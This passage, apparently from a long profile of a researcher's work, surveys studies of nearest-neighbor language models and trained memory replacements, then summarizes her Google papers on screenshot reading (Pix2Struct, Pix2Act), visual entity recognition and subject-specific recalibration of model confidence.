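This left nearly half of the gain unexplained. Xu and colleagues considered the "softmax bottleneck" as an explanation. This is a mathematical limit on the probability distributions that an output layer can produce from a vector of fixed size. Chiang, Yu and colleagues ruled out this explanation in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training* (2023). They froze a model's output layer and searched for input vectors that would make it reproduce kNN-LM's predictions. The vectors they found gave a perplexity of 16.76, about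 the same as kNN-LM's 16.92. The output layer can therefore make the better predictions, but the rest of the model does not produce the vectors needed for them.

Chiang and colleagues suggested that models learn facts too narrowly. They trained GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on invented sentences that named a villager, added an irrelevant description and then named the villager's child. When the test sentences left out the description, the model assigned far too little probability to the right child. Retrieval helped somewhat, and a small network trained to predict the next token from the datastore's keys helped more. On real Wikipedia text, the small network captured less than half of retrieval's gain but needed under 4% of the storage. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that it was still not fully clear why retrieval helps.

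### Rare words

After inspecting examples where retrieval helped most, Khandelwal and colleagues thought it was especially useful for rare patterns, such as names and facts. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues tested this in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025), using GPT-2 XL and a version of WikiText-103 with more rare tokens in its test set. Retrieval lowered overall perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68, but the benefit came mainly from common tokens. When the correct token occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, retrieval lowered its average probability. Most of the rare tokens were not among the retrieved neighbors.

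This is good evidence against the original explanation, but not conclusive. Perplexity depends on the logarithm of each probability, so retrieval could lower perplexity on rare tokens by raising a few very low probabilities, even if the average probability fell.

Retrieval does seem to help with grammar in sentences that contain rare words. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked whether the grammatical one got the higher probability. On relative clauses with rare words, GPT-2 XL chose correctly 41% of the time without retrieval and 70% with it. With common words, its accuracy rose from 89% to 95%, so the gap between rare and common words narrowed from 48 points to 25. Retrieved examples helped most when they had the same grammatical structure as the test sentence. This is compatible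 with Nishida and colleagues' result, because choosing between two sentences does not require the model to predict the rare word itself.

### Generated text and reasoning

Lower perplexity does not necessarily mean better writing. In *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) had a small GPT-2 model continue Wikipedia passages with and without retrieval. Three professional editors and teachers compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the version without retrieval 51% of the time. The sample is too small to rule out a slight difference, but automatic measures also showed no consistent gain from retrieval.

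This is partly because retrieval improved predictions for only 42% of tokens in the test text. Average perplexity fell because some of those improvements were very large, while most other predictions became slightly worse. In a long generated passage, the many small losses can cancel out the few large gains. Retrieval also became less certain as the passage grew, probably because the system was searching with its own imperfect text instead of human-written text.

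Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Retrieval lowered perplexity when the datastore matched the text and raised it otherwise. It gave small gains on simple classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, but usually lowered scores on tasks that need reasoning. Llama 2's score on grade-school math problems fell from 14.8% to 12.1% with a datastore of Wikipedia, news and reviews. Many of the other losses were under one point, so the results are stronger evidence that retrieval does not help reasoning than that it seriously harms it.

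In one example, the model alone correctly named Tesco as the largest supermarket chain in the UK. With retrieval, it answered Asda because the datastore contained a similar phrase, "supermarket giant Asda", which did not answer the question.

Better search would solve only part of this problem. When Geng and colleagues made sure that the correct answer was always among the neighbors, accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, rose from 25% to 50%. kNN-LM can make a stored next token more likely, but it does not take the retrieved passages as input and reason about them. This limitation probably applies beyond these experiments, which used fairly small models and datastores of at most 610 million tokens.

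### Cost and more selective retrieval

Storage is a serious obstacle. Xu and colleagues' datastore for WikiText-103 took up about 300 gigabytes, although the text is about half a gigabyte. Compression helps, sometimes without reducing accuracy. Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Junxian He, Graham Neubig and Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick in which halving the length of the vectors slightly improved perplexity, from 16.46 to 16.25.

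The original method also gives retrieval the same weight for every token, even when the neighbors are poor matches. In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022), Drozdov, Wang and colleagues raised the weight when the retrieved contexts were close in meaning to the current one. This improved perplexity by nearly 4% over ordinary kNN-LM. Khandelwal and her co-authors had suggested something similar for the neural cache in 2018.

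### Documents in the prompt

Most retrieval systems today use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant passages and places them in the model's prompt. The model processes them like any other text, so it can compare passages, combine facts and detect when a passage doesn't answer the question. kNN-LM retrieves separately for each token and changes only the final probabilities. It takes up no space in the prompt but gives the model much less opportunity to reason about the retrieved text.

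In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) used five question-answering tests to compare kNN-LM with adding retrieved documents to the prompt. With Mistral 7B, adding documents raised the HotpotQA score from 21.0 to 29.8, while kNN-LM raised it only to 21.2. With the older Llama 2, adding documents lowered the score from 22.7 to 19.6, so a model has to be able to use the passages it receives. Current models are much stronger than either and probably use retrieved passages better.

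### Replacing the datastore with a trained memory

Wei and colleagues' main proposal was a network that imitates retrieval. They ran a kNN search for every position in the training text and saved the resulting distributions. They then trained a separate 1-billion-parameter network to produce those distributions from the language model's internal vectors. At test time, the system mixes the network's prediction with the language model's, much as kNN-LM mixes in retrieved results, but it needs no datastore. By their figures, a 4-gigabyte network replaces 40 terabytes of stored vectors. The network raised Mistral's average over the five tests from 32.1 to 36.1, compared with 33.4 for documents in the prompt and 32.6 for kNN-LM. On HotpotQA, putting documents in the prompt still worked better.

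Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, from the same laboratory in Shanghai, used a small Transformer as the memory and trained it with the loss

L = β KL(p_kNN ‖ p_Mem) + (1 − β)(−log p_Mem(y)).

The first term measures how far the memory's distribution is from the one that retrieval produced, and the second is the usual penalty for giving the true next token y a low probability. On WikiText-103, the memory lowered GPT-2 small's perplexity from 24.89 to 13.36, better than kNN-LM's 15.62. With the larger GPT-2 XL, perplexity with the memory was 10.93, but continuing to train the whole model on the same text gave 10.16. The memory has a clearer advantage in speed. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it increased running time by 28%, compared with 51% for adding documents to the prompt and 117% for kNN-LM.

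However, a trained memory lacks two of the datastore's benefits. Adding new text to a datastore requires only one pass through the model, while adding it to a trained memory requires more training. With a trained memory, users also cannot look up the stored examples behind a prediction.

This line of work is still active. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) applies the approach to larger memories and text collections. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) moves further from kNN-LM by training the memory on its combined prediction with the language model, instead of only training it to imitate a retriever.

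### Lookup tables inside the model

The Chinese company DeepSeek has built a different kind of lookup, called Engram, into the language model itself. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system uses a fixed formula, called a hash, to match the last few tokens to entries in a large table. The entries are vectors learned in training, which the model adjusts to suit the current context and adds to its internal state. According to *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026), this means the model doesn't have to use computation on simple word patterns. Because the tokens alone determine which entries are needed, the system can also fetch them early from cheaper, slower memory.

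Engram matches short word sequences instead of using kNN-LM's search for similar contexts. Khandelwal and colleagues had found such sequences nearly useless, but they had mixed them in only at the final prediction. Engram adds its vectors partway through the network, so later layers can process them. *NGM* (2026) lists several related designs, including one in a Qwen model, which suggests that some developers now find lookup tables practical when the search is this simple.

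Researchers still use the original methods for more specialized purposes. *kNNProxy* (2026) adapts kNN-LM to detect machine-written text, and *TokenShapley* (2025) uses kNN-LM's datastore to trace which parts of a context influenced a model's output. In translation, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) uses kNN-MT, and *Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation* (2025) speeds up kNN-MT's slow search.

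## Research at Google since 2021

At Google, Khandelwal moved away from nearest-neighbor retrieval. She lists four papers from her time there and is not the first author of any of them. Three are about images, and she co-wrote those with Kenton Lee, Mandar Joshi, Hexiang Hu and Kristina Toutanova.

### Reading screenshots

*Pix2Struct* (Lee, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a single model for material that mixes words with pictures and layout, such as charts, forms and app screens. The model takes only pixels as input and produces text. Most earlier systems relied on optical character recognition, which turns pictures of text into text, or on the code behind an app's screen, and each kind of material needed its own tools. Khandelwal was the seventh of ten authors on the paper, which was first posted in 2022.

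They trained the model on 80 million screenshots of web pages. For each page, they reduced the HTML, the code that defines the page, to its visible text and the names and descriptions of its images. They then drew a box around part of the screenshot, covered half of the text inside it, and trained the model to write the simplified HTML for everything in the box. The model learned to read by reproducing the uncovered text, and to caption pictures by producing their descriptions. It had to guess the covered text from context, much as in BERT's training.

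An image Transformer cuts a picture into small patches and treats each one as a token. The standard method resizes every picture to the same shape, which distorts a tall phone screen or a long infographic. Pix2Struct keeps the picture's proportions and scales it to fit as many patches as possible within a limit. With a limit of 2,048 patches, a square picture is cut into 45 rows of 45 patches, and a picture four times as tall as it is wide is cut into 90 rows of 22. The model also receives each patch's row and column.

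Lee and colleagues printed questions about a picture across the top of it, so the model read them like any other text in the image. For tasks about one button, they drew a box around the button.

| Task | Pix2Struct, larger version | Best earlier pixel-only model | Best earlier system with OCR or other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts (ChartQA) | 58.6 | 41.8 | 45.5 |
| Descriptions of app screens (Screen2Words) | 109.4 | 56.4 | 64.3 |
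| Questions about scanned documents (DocVQA) | 76.6 | 67.5 | 84.7 |
| Captions for photos containing text (TextCaps) | 95.5 | 145.0 | 160.4 |

Scores use different scales for different tasks, but higher is always better. Pix2Struct set records on six of nine benchmarks among single models trained on one task at a time. It did best on charts and app screens, where earlier systems had little training data, but trailed other models on scanned documents and photographs. The leading photo models had trained on more than 10 billion captioned images. On scanned documents, a text-only model given OCR output scored about 81, so the page image added little.

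The HTML task was essential. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with more training on reading plain text, a smaller model's DocVQA score fell from 67.8 to 12.2.

### Operating interfaces from pixels

*From Pixels to UI Actions* (Shaw, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) introduced Pix2Act, an agent that uses a mouse and keyboard and is built from the smaller Pix2Struct model, with 282 million parameters. Khandelwal was seventh of nine authors. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot with the instruction printed at the top and the mouse pointer drawn in, but not the page's code. It then writes an action as text, such as a click at a position on a 32-by-32 grid.

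Shaw and colleagues first trained the agent to copy human demonstrations of 59 small browser tasks from a benchmark called MiniWob++, such as choosing a date or sorting numbers by dragging them. This gave an average score of 66.5 out of 100. They then improved it with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out several sequences of actions before choosing one. In state s, the search explores the action a with the highest value of

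Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + n(s, a)).

Q is the average reward the search has found after taking that action, and p is the probability the agent gives it. N counts visits to the state, n counts how often the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term favors high-probability actions that the search has seldom tried. Shaw and colleagues trained the agent on the successful runs, searched again with the improved agent and trained it once more. The score rose to 93.1 and then 96.2, with no search at test time.

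Human crowdworkers averaged 94.3 on the same tasks. CC-Net, a 2022 system that used both screenshots and the page's code, scored 96.3, about the same as Pix2Act. Without the code, CC-Net's score dropped by 75%, so Shaw and colleagues estimated that Pix2Act did nearly four times as well from pixels alone. Most of this advantage probably came from Pix2Struct, since an agent that started from random weights and copied the same demonstrations scored 17.1.

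The agent's win over humans covers only the simpler kinds of interaction in MiniWob++. Of the benchmark's 104 tasks, Shaw and colleagues left out those that needed scrolling, most that needed copying and pasting, and several with moving objects. They chose tasks by what their software could support, not by how well the agent did. The search also needed tasks that it could restart and that were scored automatically, which real websites rarely offer. The agent did not transfer well to new tasks. When the researchers withheld nine tasks from the demonstrations, it scored 28.3 on them, compared with 65.5 when it had trained on them.

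Shaw and colleagues also tested Pix2Act on WebShop, a simulated store with 1.1 million Amazon products. Pix2Act scored 46.7, behind the best systems that read the page's HTML. The researchers accepted that text from the page is useful when it is available, partly because it lets an agent draw on what large language models have learned in training.

Some later agents combine screenshots with text. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a setup, developed by Joel Zhang, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the video game *Pokémon Blue*. The model received a screenshot overlaid with data from the game's memory, along with a text map of the places already explored. It got through long mazes and puzzles that spanned several maps, apparently from the text descriptions alone. This task is far longer than any in MiniWob++, but it doesn't test working from pixels. More recent research on that problem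 includes *PixelOne* (2026), which aims to find the place on a screen that an instruction refers to, a task called "GUI grounding", in a single pass through the model.

### Linking images to Wikipedia

Image-recognition tests usually have a fixed list of answers, such as bird species or car models. Hu, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition*, set a much broader task called OVEN. Given a photo and a question such as "What is the model of the car?", a system must pick the right entry from about 6 million in the English Wikipedia. The question specifies what to identify, since the same photo might also show a tree. Khandelwal was fourth of eight authors.

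They built the test from 14 existing datasets, whose labels they matched to about 20,500 Wikipedia entries. Models could train on only some of these entries. The score is 2SU/(S + U), the harmonic mean of accuracy on entries seen in training (S) and accuracy on unseen entries (U), so it is low if either accuracy is low.

Hu and colleagues compared PaLI, a Google model, with systems based on OpenAI's CLIP. PaLI writes a name, and a text search then finds the closest Wikipedia title. The CLIP systems compare the photo and question with stored vectors for the entries, which is closer to Khandelwal's earlier retrieval work. On questions that people had checked, the largest PaLI model scored 31.6, with 40.3% accuracy on seen entries and 26.0% on unseen ones. The best CLIP system scored 12.4. People with search engines scored 77.7 on a sample of 100 questions but took more than four minutes per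 question.

This version of PaLI led partly because it was larger, with 17 billion parameters compared with under 1 billion for the CLIP system. A 3-billion-parameter PaLI scored 20.8. On rarely viewed Wikipedia entries, the CLIP system matched or beat the largest PaLI. PaLI's mistakes were more often too general, while the CLIP system more often failed to take the question into account.

Later work has made the comparison approach more competitive. *Seeing and Knowing in the Wild* (Zhou, Halilaj and colleagues, 2025) added descriptions and relationships from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Its smallest model was 35 times smaller than the previous best but improved accuracy on unseen entries by 10.5%. *WikiCLIP* (Ning, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also used this approach, because models that write out names take a lot of computing power to run. According to *M³-VQA* (2026), however,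 OVEN lacks images that involve several entities, so that benchmark uses newly collected images.

### Calibration that differs by subject

Khandelwal's CV lists calibration among her main research interests. She co-wrote *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024), which Xiang Lisa Li of Stanford worked on as an intern at Google DeepMind. They studied multiple-choice questions, where a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it picks. If confidence is reliable, a system can abstain when its confidence is low.

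A model can be calibrated on average and still be badly calibrated on every subject. Suppose it answers 100 math questions and 100 history questions, all with 80% confidence, and gets 65 of the math questions and 95 of the history questions right. Overall, 160 of its 200 answers are right, which matches its 80% confidence. But it is overconfident by 15 points in math and underconfident by 15 points in history, so someone who asks only about math will trust it too much.

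The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_i (n_i / N) · |conf_i − acc_i|.

Here n_i is the number of answers in bin i, N is the total, and conf_i and acc_i are the bin's average confidence and accuracy. In the example, the error is 0 for the two subjects together and 0.15 for each one separately.

Li and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects, Meta's LLaMA-65B had a lower error overall than on most individual subjects. Some of that difference may be noise, because smaller sets of questions tend to produce larger gaps. Li and colleagues report the same pattern on XNLI, a larger dataset that tests in 15 languages whether one sentence follows from another.

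#### Predicting a precision curve

Their solution was a second model, the recalibrator, which takes a few questions from a subject, without their answers, and predicts how reliable the first model will be on that subject. It outputs a precision curve f(t), the share of answers with confidence above t that are right. For example, if f(0.5) = 0.8, then 80% of the answers given with more than 50% confidence are right.

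To train the predictor, Li and colleagues made 20,000 sets of questions by mixing subjects in random proportions, such as 80% algebra and 20% virology. They knew the right answers, so they could calculate the true curve for each mixture. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to predict the curve at ten thresholds, from 0.1 to 1.0, after reading 20 of the questions. Overestimating precision is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the system will then answer when it should abstain, so they multiplied the squared error by 5 wherever the prediction was too high. At a target precision of 0.90, this raised the share of mixtures that met the target from 68% to 85%.

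The system chooses the lowest threshold at which the curve reaches the target precision. If the predicted precision is 0.84 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.92 at 0.7, a straight line between the two points gives a threshold of 0.675 for a target of 0.90. The system then answers questions on that subject only when the first model's confidence is above 0.675. On a subject where the model is more reliable, the curve reaches 0.90 at a lower threshold, so the system can answer more questions.

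The same curve can also correct the confidence scores. Suppose 100 answers have confidence above 0.6 and 80% of them are right, while 40 of them have confidence above 0.8 and 90% of those are right. Then 80 − 36 = 44 of the 60 answers between 0.6 and 0.8 are right, so their confidence should be about 0.73.

#### Results at three target precisions

The table shows the results for LLaMA-65B and Google's PaLM 2-Large on new mixtures of MMLU subjects. Success is the share of mixtures in which the chosen threshold reached the target. Recall is the share of the model's correct answers that the threshold keeps. The baseline averages the curves of all subjects and uses the same threshold for every mixture.

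| Model | Target precision | Recalibrator: success | Recalibrator: recall | Average curve: success | Average curve: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-Large | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| PaLM 2-Large | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| PaLM 2-Large | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
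| LLaMA-65B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The baseline's 99% success rate in the last row is nearly worthless because its threshold was so high that it discarded 98% of the correct answers. The recalibrator succeeded less often but kept 23% of the correct answers, while a perfect curve would have kept 39%.

Li and colleagues describe this as the only case in which a baseline succeeded more often, but the average curve also did slightly better in their results for PaLM 2 at 0.95, on both success and recall. Their headline gain of 21 points at 0.90 is over a different baseline, a single curve for all the training questions pooled, which succeeded 64% of the time. The gain over the average curve is 7 points. The method is therefore clearly useful at 0.85 and 0.90, but its advantage at 0.95 is doubtful for PaLM 2.

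The recalibrator did worse with the smaller LLaMA-30B, where the average curve succeeded more often at all three precision targets. At the 0.95 target, the recalibrator succeeded only 52% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that a weaker model seldom reaches 95% precision on any mixture, so the recalibrator has few training examples of how to reach it.

When Li and colleagues calculated a curve directly from the 20 questions and their correct answers, PaLM 2 met the 0.90 target only 47% of the time. With the recalibrator, it met the target 81% of the time using five questions and no answers. The recalibrator also did better than the baselines on XNLI categories that the researchers had left out of training, with success rates of 79%, 74% and 69% at the three targets.

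Recalibration reduced PaLM 2's calibration error on MMLU from 0.063 to 0.053, and LLaMA-65B's from 0.109 to 0.074. Temperature scaling, the standard correction, left PaLM 2's error at 0.063. It adjusts all of a model's confidence scores with one constant, so it cannot correct overconfidence in math and underconfidence in history at the same time.

Recalibration still doesn't guarantee that a model will meet the target, and even at 0.90, PaLM 2 missed it in 15% of mixtures. Training a recalibrator also requires many labeled questions sorted by subject, and each language model needs its own recalibrator. The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions. Open-ended questions can have many correct answers, which makes calibration harder to define, and Li and colleagues left that problem to future work.

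### Publications after 2024

The recalibration paper, from March 2024, is the newest on Khandelwal's homepage. *Gemini 2.5* names her as one of more than 3,000 contributors, but it lists them in random order and does not give her role.
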